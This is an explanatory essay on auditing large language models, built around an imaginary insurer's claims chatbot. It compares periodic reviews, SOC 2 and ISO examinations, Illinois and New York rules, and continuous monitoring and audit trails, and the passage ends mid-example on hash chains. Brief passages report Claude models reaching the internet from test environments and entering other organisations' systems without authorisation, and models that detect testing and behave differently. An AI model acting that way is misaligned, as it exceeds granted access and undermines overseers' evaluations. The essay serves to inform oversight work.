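# The limits of observability and periodic review in auditing large language models

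## How software is audited, and what language models change

Software auditing is the systematic checking of a program, or of the organisation that builds and runs it, against criteria set in advance. Companies and regulators mostly do this by reviewing development practice at intervals, often once a year, and by recording what the program does while it runs, which engineers call observability. Both methods were developed for software that people write line by line. To make a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody writes the resulting rules. Auditors, researchers and governments disagree about how far these methods can show that such a system behaves acceptably, and that the people who built and run it used data acceptably.

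### Audit and assurance

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, by someone able to report an unfavourable result. Its purpose is assurance, meaning justified confidence for people who cannot check for themselves. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements of an assurance engagement: three parties (one prepares the information, one relies on it and one examines it), a suitable subject, criteria to measure it against, evidence, and a written report giving the examiner's conclusion. If an accountant only carries out agreed steps and reports the facts, without a conclusion, the profession does not count the work as assurance.

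People can also place more confidence in an audit than the work behind it supports. ICAEW calls this false assurance, and it can arise without fraud. For example, many readers of a company's annual report assume that the auditors vouched for the whole document, when their opinion covers only the financial statements.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, classify auditors by their relationship to the organisation. An internal auditor works there. An external auditor is independent, but the organisation hires and pays them. A third-party auditor, such as a regulator, journalist or non-profit group, neither belongs to the organisation nor is paid by it. However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable models, use "third-party" for independent auditors whom the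 developer may well be paying. Internal audits also have a credibility problem because companies rarely share the results with anyone outside, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?*.

### Periodic review

A periodic review is a scheduled examination of an organisation's development practices, controls and records. NASA's *Basics of Software Auditing*, a handbook page for the agency's software projects, describes the routine. The auditors and the project team agree on the criteria in writing, ideally before the project starts, so that the developers know which standards and plans they have to follow. The auditors turn the criteria into a checklist, then look for evidence by reading records, interviewing people and watching them work. A check can be as simple as pulling a sample of problem reports and seeing whether each has the required fields and signatures. The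 auditors must not have worked on the project themselves.

One NASA audit schedule covers every part of a project's development plan over a year. A new version of a standard, a major defect or a large change of staff can trigger an extra audit. Commercial software suppliers undergo similar audits when they seek a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate to show customers.

Most of this evidence concerns how people work. NASA's auditors may also check that the finished product meets its specification, but much of the confidence comes from inferring that a team that plans, tests and records its work properly will probably produce software that does what the plan says.

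### Observability

The term comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes. Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, introduced it in 1960 to deal with quantities that an engineer needs but cannot measure. He defined the state of a system as the smallest collection of numbers that one must know now to predict its later behaviour. An output is anything that one can measure directly. For a linear system with constant properties, the relations are

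$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Fx + Gu, \qquad y = Hx,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the inputs and $y$ the outputs. The system is observable if a record of inputs and outputs over some stretch of time is enough to work out the state. There is an exact test. If the state has $n$ components, stack the matrices $H, HF, \dots, HF^{n-1}$ on top of one another; the system is observable if and only if the stack has rank $n$.

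A car moving at constant speed illustrates the test. Its state is its position and speed. An observer who can measure only position can calculate the speed from two readings a second apart, but one who can see only the speedometer cannot learn where the car started, however long they watch.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only one part of a linear system, the part that the inputs can influence and the outputs reveal. Two systems can therefore produce the same outputs from the same inputs and still differ inside. Kalman added that nothing was then known about the nonlinear case. Mathematicians have since found criteria for some nonlinear systems, but a language model is nonlinear and enormous, so the theorem does not apply to one. It does show that measuring a system from outside can miss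 part of it even in the linear case, which is the best understood.

Software engineers borrowed the term "observability" and use it more loosely. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common tools for recording what programs do. Its *Observability primer* describes observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings. This requires the program to emit signals, of which there are three main kinds. A log is a series of time-stamped messages about events. A metric is a number measured over time, such as requests per second or the share of requests that fail. A trace records, in order, the steps taken to handle one request, from the customer's click through each service involved and back.

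Developers decide in advance which signals a program will emit, and they usually have to change the code to get any they left out. Software has no rank test for observability either. A team judges its system observable when its records have let it explain past faults.

### Five premises about ordinary software

Periodic review and observability both lean on five premises:

1. Someone has specified the program's behaviour in writing.
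2. An auditor can read the code.
3. The same input gives the same output.
4. Changes are discrete, and someone records each one.
5. Data sits where people can list it, trace it and delete it.

A reviewer in June can treat the tests a program passed in March as evidence of its current behavior only if the program gives repeatable results and the change log is complete. An engineer looking at the trace of a failed request needs the code to explain the failure and repeatability to reproduce it.

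The example from here on is an imaginary insurer that for years has handled household claims with a rule-based program. The program approves payment if the policy is in force, the cause of damage is on the covered list, the amount is below 1,000 pounds and the customer has made no other claim in twelve months. Otherwise it sends the claim to a person. The rules appear in a specification, and a programmer can point to the line of code that carries out each one. The same claim, with the same customer record, gets the same answer each time. When the insurer raises the limit to 1,500 pounds, a dated entry records who changed it. Customer data is stored in database tables, where a clerk can find and erase a person's rows.

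The five premises are idealisations, and real programs fall short of them. Large programs run to millions of lines that no auditor reads in full, timing faults come and go, engineers make emergency fixes, and copies of deleted records remain in backups. Ordinary software still meets the premises well enough for auditors to do their work, and language models should be judged by the same standard.

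The insurer now adds a claims assistant, a chatbot that holds 50,000 conversations a month. It explains what a policy covers, collects the details of a loss and opens a claim. The insurer rents the underlying language model from an AI developer, sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back.

### How the assistant produces an answer

The developer began with training data, a very large body of text including web pages, books and computer code. Software split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, another program compared those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusted the weights slightly to make that token more likely,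 repeating this across an immense number of passages. The developer then trained the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it would follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The finished weights are stored in a file and do not change until someone trains the model again.

When a customer writes to the assistant, the insurer's software builds a longer text around the message. The system prompt comes first and contains the insurer's standing instructions to help with household claims, be polite and never promise payment. Ordinary search software then adds passages from the insurer's policy documents that seem relevant, a step called retrieval. The model receives all of this together with the conversation so far.

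It then computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one by a weighted lottery known as sampling. The chosen token joins the text and the process repeats until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the lottery is. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws it with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

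Suppose the reply so far reads "Burst pipes are", and the candidates for the next word are "usually" with probability 0.7, "always" with 0.2 and "never" with 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks among them with those probabilities. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The wrong word, "never", is now rare, but if a thousand customers a month reach this point, about nineteen of them will still read it.

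The assistant also has tools, which are ordinary code that the model can trigger by producing a request in a set format, for example to look up a policy number or open a claim. The insurer's software carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as more text.

### Which premises survive

A written specification is a weaker basis for auditing a language model than for auditing a rule-based program. The insurer can still write down its requirements, including that the assistant must never promise payment and must hand over to a person when an injury is mentioned, and an auditor can test against them. But the rule-based program follows its specification because a programmer turned each clause into code, whereas the system prompt is more input text that shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs, usually in the intended direction.

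A description of how the developer built the model cannot replace a specification either. Cen and Alur explain that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the model's design, the learning algorithm and the settings. They add that the same training procedure can also produce models that differ in these ways.

Criteria for outcomes depend less on the technology being audited. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules specify which selection rates and impact ratios the auditor must calculate for each sex and ethnic group, whatever technology the tool uses. But Cen and Alur found that the rules don't specify how to construct test data when historical records are insufficient, or exactly what counts as statistically significant. Two competent auditors could therefore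 follow the rules and reach different results.

Auditors can check the software around a language model by reading the code, but they cannot check the model itself that way. The insurer's search software, tools and permission checks are ordinary programs. If the payment tool refuses any sum above 1,000 pounds without a human signature, an auditor can read that limit and rely on it, no matter what the model produces. An auditor can also read the code that runs the model, but would learn little from it, because it performs the same multiplications and additions whether the reply is right or wrong. The difference comes from the weights. Researchers can work out part of what particular weights do, but no one can yet translate a whole model into rules that an auditor could compare with a policy document.

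Language models also make results less repeatable. Two customers who type the same question can get different answers because the software picks each token partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the likeliest token, but answers can still vary because the servers' arithmetic can differ slightly from run to run. An auditor can still find statistical regularity by asking the same question a thousand times and estimating how often the answer is wrong.

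Cen and Alur count this as an advantage over auditing people, since a hiring panel cannot judge thousands of test applications and its members can hide their real preferences from the auditor. They also say the results of such tests are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong for the claims assistant, because it would hold only if the tested version, system prompt and retrieved documents matched those in daily use and the test questions resembled what customers write.

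The premise that changes are discrete and recorded holds for a careful developer, who has the file of weights. Any change to the weights makes a different file, so the developer can number and date every version. The insurer can log changes to its own system prompt, documents and tools, but it will learn of changes to the model only if the developer announces them or the contract fixes a version. Customers' questions also change, for example when people start asking about a new kind of flood damage, and no change log records this. Brundage and colleagues name all three sources of change (the model, the surrounding software and the users) and warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

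The premise about data still holds for conversations, claim files and policy documents, which sit in databases where the insurer can list, trace and delete them. It holds less well for training data. The developer may have a catalogue of that data and can delete a document from the collection, but the document has already affected an unknown number of the model's weights, and there is no single record of that effect to erase. It therefore matters a great deal whether the contract has an ordinary term letting the developer train on the insurer's conversations. If it does, a claimant's account of a burglary can affect the weights too, and deleting it from the database will not undo that.

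### Two meanings of "black box"

People call language models black boxes for two separate reasons. One is that nobody, including the developer, can yet read the weights as rules. The other is that the owner withholds the weights and the records of the model's development from outsiders. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observe that some leading developers keep most details of their models private. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives several reasons why a firm under audit might withhold information: commercial confidentiality, pressure to deliver products, ignorance of the risks its system poses, and fear that sharing too much will weaken security.

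Lack of access and lack of readability can occur separately. A supplier may withhold the code of a conventional payroll program from its customers even though the code is readable. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, but nobody can read those weights as rules. A law or contract can require an owner to grant access, but making weights readable is a research problem, and regulators cannot ensure that it is solved by a given date.

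### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues separate what an auditor can do with the model from what the auditor can learn about its history. In the table, activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an output, and fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples.

| Access | What the auditor gets | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Anyone who can open the chat window has it |
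| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or certain activations | Possible if the developer's service returns probabilities with each reply |
| White-box | Full access to the internals, including weights and activations, with the ability to fine-tune | The developer has it; the insurer would have it only with an open-weight model |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how people built and deployed the model: training data, code, documents, internal test results | The insurer can open its own prompts, code and logs; the developer controls the rest |

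Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, de facto white-box access, in which the auditor may run any analysis on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights.

Researchers define white-box access differently. Cen and Alur include the training procedure and source code but typically not the training data, while Brundage and colleagues include the training data. Two auditors could therefore both report having white-box access and rely on quite different evidence. Casper and colleagues avoid this confusion by separating the model's internals from records of how it was made.

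The insurer's system is hard to audit in practice because its most important component, the model, belongs to another company. Accountants have long handled this with a carve-out. In ICAEW's example, an IT company that outsources its payroll may leave the payroll firm's controls out of its own audit if it identifies what it has outsourced and describes how it checks the supplier, for instance by obtaining an assurance report from that firm. The insurer could carve out the rented model in the same way, but it would need a report on the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model too. If none has, the insurer can rely only on its own tests and logs and whatever the developer chooses to disclose.

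## The case for periodic reviews of development practice

Supporters of periodic review argue that many failures of AI systems begin in the organisation that builds or runs them. For example, someone leaves a test environment connected to the internet, ships a new version before the safety team has finished checking it, or lets too many people copy the weights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists weak access controls, inadequate oversight and flawed safety processes as risks that tests of models mostly leave out. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still be stolen, because its training does not protect the file of weights.

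Some recent incidents fit this account. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Both the models' actions and the internet connection were part of the problem. If internet access is on the review checklist, a reviewer can check for it by reading a test environment's network settings, without having to predict what a model will do there.

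*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) gives an older example. Researchers found that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. All the suppliers quickly improved their programs after the findings came out, which suggests that the fault lay in poor risk management, not in the technology. That seems right, though the researchers exposed the fault by testing the products, not by reviewing the suppliers' procedures.

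Reviews can also uncover facts that querying a model cannot. Cen and Alur, who generally favour testing from outside, accept that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer follows best practice. In the insurer's case, an auditor cannot learn from the claims assistant's answers who can edit the system prompt, whether a former employee's password still works, or whether anyone reads the complaints. The auditor can find out all three from records and interviews.

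Finally, the assurance profession already has rules about who may audit whom. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an opinion is only as credible as the people and evidence behind it, and that a firm should not judge controls it helped to design. She runs an assessment firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the argument. Cen and Alur note that auditors customarily audit one another and that public bodies, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States, oversee them in some industries. Auditors also have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. The collapse frightened other auditors but came too late to protect Enron's shareholders.

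### A SOC 2 examination of the claims assistant

SOC 2 is an examination that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed for companies that provide services to other companies. An accountant examines the company's controls, which are the measures it takes to ensure that something does or doesn't happen, such as requiring a second person's approval. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every examination covers security, and the company chooses which others to include. In a Type I examination, the accountant assesses whether the controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type II examination, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year.

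Suppose a bank sells the insurer's household policies under its own name and asks for a Type II report on the claims assistant. The insurer's managers write a description of the system and sign a statement that their controls met the criteria from January to June. One control is that nobody may release a change to the system prompt until a second employee has approved it and it has passed a set of test conversations.

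The auditor first obtains a list of every prompt change in the six months and compares it with the deployment logs, since a sample from an incomplete list would prove little. The auditor then picks 25 of the 140 changes at random and looks for evidence that each was approved and tested before release. The evidence is in order for 24 of them. An engineer made the remaining change on a Saturday night to stop the assistant from quoting a withdrawn policy, and nobody approved it until Monday. The auditor records this as an exception, asks for an explanation, and considers whether another control would have caught a harmful change over the weekend.

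The auditor can give an unqualified opinion, meaning that the controls met the criteria in all material respects; a qualified opinion, which is favourable apart from a stated problem; an adverse opinion; or no opinion if the evidence was insufficient. One late approval will probably not prevent an unqualified opinion, and the bank will learn of it only by reading the table of tests and exceptions later in the report.

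Samples of this size catch habitual failures and miss rare ones. If 14 of the 140 changes had lacked approval, the chance that a random sample of 25 would include none of them is

$$\binom{126}{25}\Big/\binom{140}{25} \approx 0.05.$$

If only two changes had lacked approval, the auditor would miss both about two times in three. That may be acceptable for a control like this one, but it is less reassuring if a single bad change can misinform several thousand customers within days.

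The examination also provides little evidence about the quality of the assistant's answers. The auditor checked that the test conversations ran and passed, but not whether they covered the right situations. If none of them concerns floods, the assistant could mislead flood victims even though every approval is in order. The insurer could get more relevant evidence by adding processing integrity, the category that covers whether processing is complete, valid and accurate. It might then describe a control under which staff reread 200 conversations a week, and the auditor would check that they did so and corrected the problems they found. This would still be evidence about the insurer's checking, and only indirectly about the quality of the answers.

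For the rented model, the bank would have to rely on the developer. Gomez and colleagues report that AI developers already obtain SOC 2 reports and similar security certificates, and that outside specialists test particular capabilities of their models. But they found little evidence that anyone yet provides assurance about developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

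### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. SOC 2 lets the insurer treat the assistant as ordinary software, but ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to adopt an AI policy, name who is responsible for each system, assess the risks, and separately assess how the system could affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists possible controls, including some on the origin and quality of data, and the insurer must justify leaving any out. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

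An outside body certifies the organisation in two stages, first reading the documents and then checking whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the body returns each year for a smaller audit.

The impact assessment is probably the most useful addition for the insurer, because someone has to write down what happens to a claimant who gets a wrong answer. But the standard does not set a maximum rate of wrong answers. The insurer could get a certificate even if its assistant misstated the policy in one conversation in fifty, as long as the insurer had assessed and treated that risk as its own process requires.

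### Auditing the developer, the model and the application

Mökander and colleagues propose three kinds of audit to cover what a review of one organisation leaves out. A governance audit examines how the developer decides to release a model, who is answerable for failures, and whether the developer keeps a dated record of the model's design, training and testing. A model audit examines the model before anyone builds it into a product, including how well it performs, how it handles unexpected inputs, how easily someone can extract its training data, and how often it produces falsehoods. An application audit checks whether the purpose of a product, such as the claims assistant, is lawful and within the uses the developer allows, and then examines how the product affects people.

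Each audit supplies evidence for the others. If the model audit shows that the model often misreads double negatives, the application auditor should check how the assistant handles policy exclusions, which contain many of them. If customers then receive wrong answers, the insurer should send its records to the developer, and the next governance auditor should check that the developer acted on them.

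Governance auditors need the most access, including documents, premises and staff, while application auditors can work largely from queries and public information. Mökander and colleagues propose making governance and model audits compulsory for developers. They would not extend governance audits to companies that build on someone else's model, because there are too many such companies. Under this plan nobody would review the insurer's own management, though a SOC 2 or ISO examination could cover it.

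They also concede to critics of periodic review that audits at set intervals cannot by themselves give meaningful assurance about language models, and they want continuous monitoring of applications as well.

The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have begun to sell a compromise. As Desai describes it, a SOC 2 examination is paired with certification to AIUC-1, the company's own standard for AI agents, and includes quarterly technical tests of the agent. For the insurer, accountants would sample approvals as before, while testers might try to make the assistant promise a payment or reveal another customer's claim. The tests address the complaint that auditors only look at paperwork, but at its present pace the insurer would make about 70 prompt changes between rounds.

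### What the new rules require

Until recently, American rules for the most capable models relied mainly on what developers reported about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this approach, which the California and New York laws take, with a new Illinois requirement for independent verification. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits.

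The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident involving weapons, crime by an unsupervised model, or loss of control.

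From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The company must provide all reasonably necessary material unredacted, but may require the auditor to read it on site and take no notes. The auditor's report must cover whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations, the company's internal controls, and the audit's methods and conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

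The auditor, then, mostly checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Illinois lists the subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer set the thresholds. The same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor who properly checks compliance with that ban will have to examine test results as well as procedures. Even so, the audit doesn't cover a chatbot that gives wrong advice about floods or a developer that breaks its promise not to train on customers' conversations.

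California and Virginia have started with measures on AI auditors. Three passed in 2026, but none orders a developer to undergo an audit. According to the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and testified at hearings on the California bills, California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 asks a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

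At the federal level there is a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
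3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

On paper, the accord goes further than Illinois in one respect, since the outside auditor has to assess whether the controls work, not mainly whether the company complied with its framework. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's text leaves open turning the steps into law later. Desai complains that the accord doesn't say who may carry out the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest.

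### Objections and replies

A company can follow every procedure and still release a bad model. The same is true of ordinary software, but good procedure is weaker evidence about a model because a reviewer cannot read weights like source code, and the same training process can produce different models. Mökander and colleagues largely agree, and they expect governance audits to have only an indirect effect on discrimination and misinformation.

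A better reply is that the procedure can require a test result. The insurer could forbid any release that gives more than 20 wrong answers to 2,000 test questions, and the auditor could ask the assistant some of the questions again and mark the answers independently. The audit would then produce evidence about the assistant's behaviour, though the quality of that evidence would depend on the questions. So the objection holds against reviews that check only paperwork, including many SOC 2 examinations, but not against periodic review in general.

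Critics also object that there is no agreement on what a rigorous audit of a language model involves. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standard specifies how much safety testing is enough for a frontier model. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writes that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Desai warns that two developers could meet the White House commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

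Language models are difficult to audit partly because their behaviour is hard to measure. Mökander and colleagues discuss TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on 38 subjects that researchers use to estimate how often a model is truthful. A high score would not show that the model is truthful about a specialised field such as household insurance.

Defenders answer that standards usually follow demand. California's working groups may write some, and Brundage and colleagues have proposed AI Assurance Levels to grade an audit's thoroughness. That forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone who has to interpret an audit report now, and the first Illinois audits are only a little over a year away.

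The most worrying objection is that weak audits make things worse. "Audit-washing" means using a narrow or undemanding audit to make a system look more thoroughly checked than it is. The insurer could put "independently audited" on its website after a SOC 2 examination that covered only security, and few customers would ask what the auditor had left out. Mökander and colleagues accept that claims to have been audited are hard to verify without clear institutions to back them, and may add to the harm. They also see a risk of collusion, because a private auditor needs to stay on good terms with the companies that hire it.

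Disclosure rules help with this, because a reader of an Illinois report will at least see the audit's methods, the conflicts of interest and the company's reasons for any redactions. Illinois also bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms. It addresses part of this problem by limiting the same auditor to ten consecutive years, according to Cen and Alur, but an auditor could still develop a close relationship with a company in that time.

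### New York's bias audits

New York City has required annual audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$.

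*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) examined how many employers published these audits. Its 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, searching as job applicants would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a human judgement. Employers make that assessment themselves and don't have to disclose it, so outsiders can't tell an employer with no duty to publish from one that is ignoring the law.

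In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller (2025) audited the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two. When the state's auditors called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

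Most of these failings come from how the city drafted and enforced the law. A New York employer can decide for itself that the law doesn't cover its hiring tool, whereas a listed company can't decide that it has no accounts to audit. There is no register of tools that an inspector could use to identify missing audits. Cen and Alur put the maximum fine at 1,500 dollars per violation, and an employer whose audit shows a poor ratio has no duty under this law to change anything. Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its audit duty depends on computing power and revenue, and from 2027 developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. Each developer must also send its redacted audit report to two state offices, which will notice if one doesn't arrive.

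The Comptroller's work is also some evidence for periodic review. The state's auditors examined an organisation's procedures, repeated one of its checks, and found many times more possible violations than the organisation had.

Even with better drafting, an auditor would still depend on the records the client can supply. Many applicants never state their sex or ethnicity, so the auditor has to calculate the ratios from those who do, and they may not be typical. A single employer may also have too few applicants for a reliable figure, so the city's rules allow several employers to pool their data, provided that each one already using the tool contributes its own. Pooling makes the statistics steadier, but an employer whose own ratio is 0.75 can then publish a summary showing 0.9.

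## The case for continuous monitoring and audit trails

New York's auditors mostly work from records of real hiring decisions, but they review those records only once a year. Supporters of continuous monitoring want evidence from the running system every day, because nobody can fully reproduce real use in a test before release.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, makes the case for continuous monitoring. Developers test models in controlled settings, but customers ask things that no tester thought of. A model can answer a question well in a test and badly a week later. Faults can also come from how the model interacts with the software around it. Some models detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

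A release test can also miss rare failures because it covers too few conversations. Suppose that in one conversation out of 10,000, the claims assistant tells a customer to switch the power back on in a flooded kitchen. A test of 2,000 conversations would miss this about 82% of the time, even if they were a perfect sample of real ones. In a month of 50,000 conversations, about five customers would get that advice. The insurer's logs could contain all five cases, but someone would still have to find them.

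By 2008, many software engineers had accepted a similar argument and were adopting DevOps, which builds testing and monitoring into the whole life of a program. MLOps later extended the idea to machine learning. Rao and colleagues think those tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

### A trace of one conversation

A customer writes that a pipe has burst in her kitchen and asks whether she is covered. The insurer's software finds two relevant policy passages and sends them to the model with her message. The model requests a policy lookup, the software runs it, and the model replies that her policy covers the damage above an excess of 250 pounds. The trace of this exchange stores each step as a span, a timed record with named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* standardises the field names so engineers can read traces from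 different products in the same way.

| Part | What the trace can hold | In this conversation | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Standing instructions and the customer's messages | "A pipe has burst in my kitchen" | No |
| Model | Name requested, exact version that answered, temperature | Version of 14 May, temperature 0.5 | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | Identifier and relevance score of each | Water damage clause, 0.95; table of excesses, 0.87 | No |
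| Tool call | Name of the tool | Policy lookup | Yes |
| Tool input and result | What the model asked for and got back | Policy number; in force, excess 250 pounds | No |
| Output | Text of the reply | "Your policy covers this..." | No |
| Cost | Tokens in and out | 5,500 in, 200 out | Yes |

The insurer works out the cost from the token counts. At 2 pounds per million input tokens and 10 pounds per million output tokens, this conversation cost 1.3 pence. When a system reports both used and billable tokens, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI Metrics* require the billable figure.

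The exact model version is especially useful to a company that rents its model, because the field changes if the developer replaces the May version with a July one, provided the developer reports the version accurately. The document identifiers are useful only if the insurer keeps old versions of its policy documents, because otherwise nobody can look up what the water damage clause said that day.

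With the default settings, an auditor could see which version replied and how long the reply was, but not whether it was right. The insurer has to turn on content recording. The field names may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by late August.

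### Automated scores and alerts

Nobody at the insurer can read 50,000 conversations a month, so a program has to score them. It might apply a fixed rule, such as searching for a promise of payment, or ask a second language model whether the reply agrees with the policy passages. The second model also makes mistakes, so people have to check a sample of its scores. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* define a standard record for each result, which holds the name of the measure, the score, a label such as "pass" or "fail" and an explanation, and links them to the reply. TrueFoundry, a software supplier, points out that OpenTelemetry only records the score, so the insurer has to supply the program that produces it.

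An alert then compares each day's scores with the normal level. The assistant holds about 1,670 conversations a day. If the scorer normally fails 2% of them, about 33 fail each day, with a standard deviation of about 6. The insurer could set an alert at 51 failures, roughly three standard deviations above normal. If a bad prompt change doubles the failure rate, about 67 conversations will fail and an engineer will hear of it the same day, whereas an annual reviewer might learn of it months later.

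A daily total can hide a serious fault that affects few people. Suppose 17 customers a day ask about floods, and the assistant starts to get half of those conversations wrong. The total rises only to about 42, which is not enough to trigger an alert. A separate alert for flood questions would easily catch the fault, but only if someone had already set one up.

### Audit trails

Traces show what an assistant did, but not who allowed it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to find out which model version and prompts were live, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. At many companies, that information is spread across test records, configuration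 files and emails.

They propose recording all of this in one audit trail. During development, software adds an entry when someone registers a dataset, starts fine-tuning, tests a model or saves a version. After release, it records deployments, changes to prompts and settings, triggered safety filters, signs of drift, and incidents. People record their own decisions: approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements, such as a statement that the company holds a licence for its data. Each decision has a named owner, a reason and a scope.

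A chain of hashes makes later edits visible. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short value, and even a small change to the text gives a different value. The hash of each entry $e_i$ also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

In a toy version, each entry is represented by its date in June, the starting hash is $h_0 = 10$, and $H$ multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the date and keeps the last two digits. The three entries below concern the Saturday-night prompt change that nobody approved until Monday. Someone later changes the release date from 6 to 8 June so that approval appears to have come the same day.

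| Entry | Date | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident opened | 5 June | 7 × 10 + 5 = 75 | 75 |
| 2. Prompt changed | 6 June, altered to 8 June | 7 × 75 + 6 = 531, so 31 | 7 × 75 + 8 = 533, so 33 |
| 3. Change approved | 8 June | 7 × 31 + 8 = 225, so 25 | 7 × 33 + 8 = 239, so 39 |

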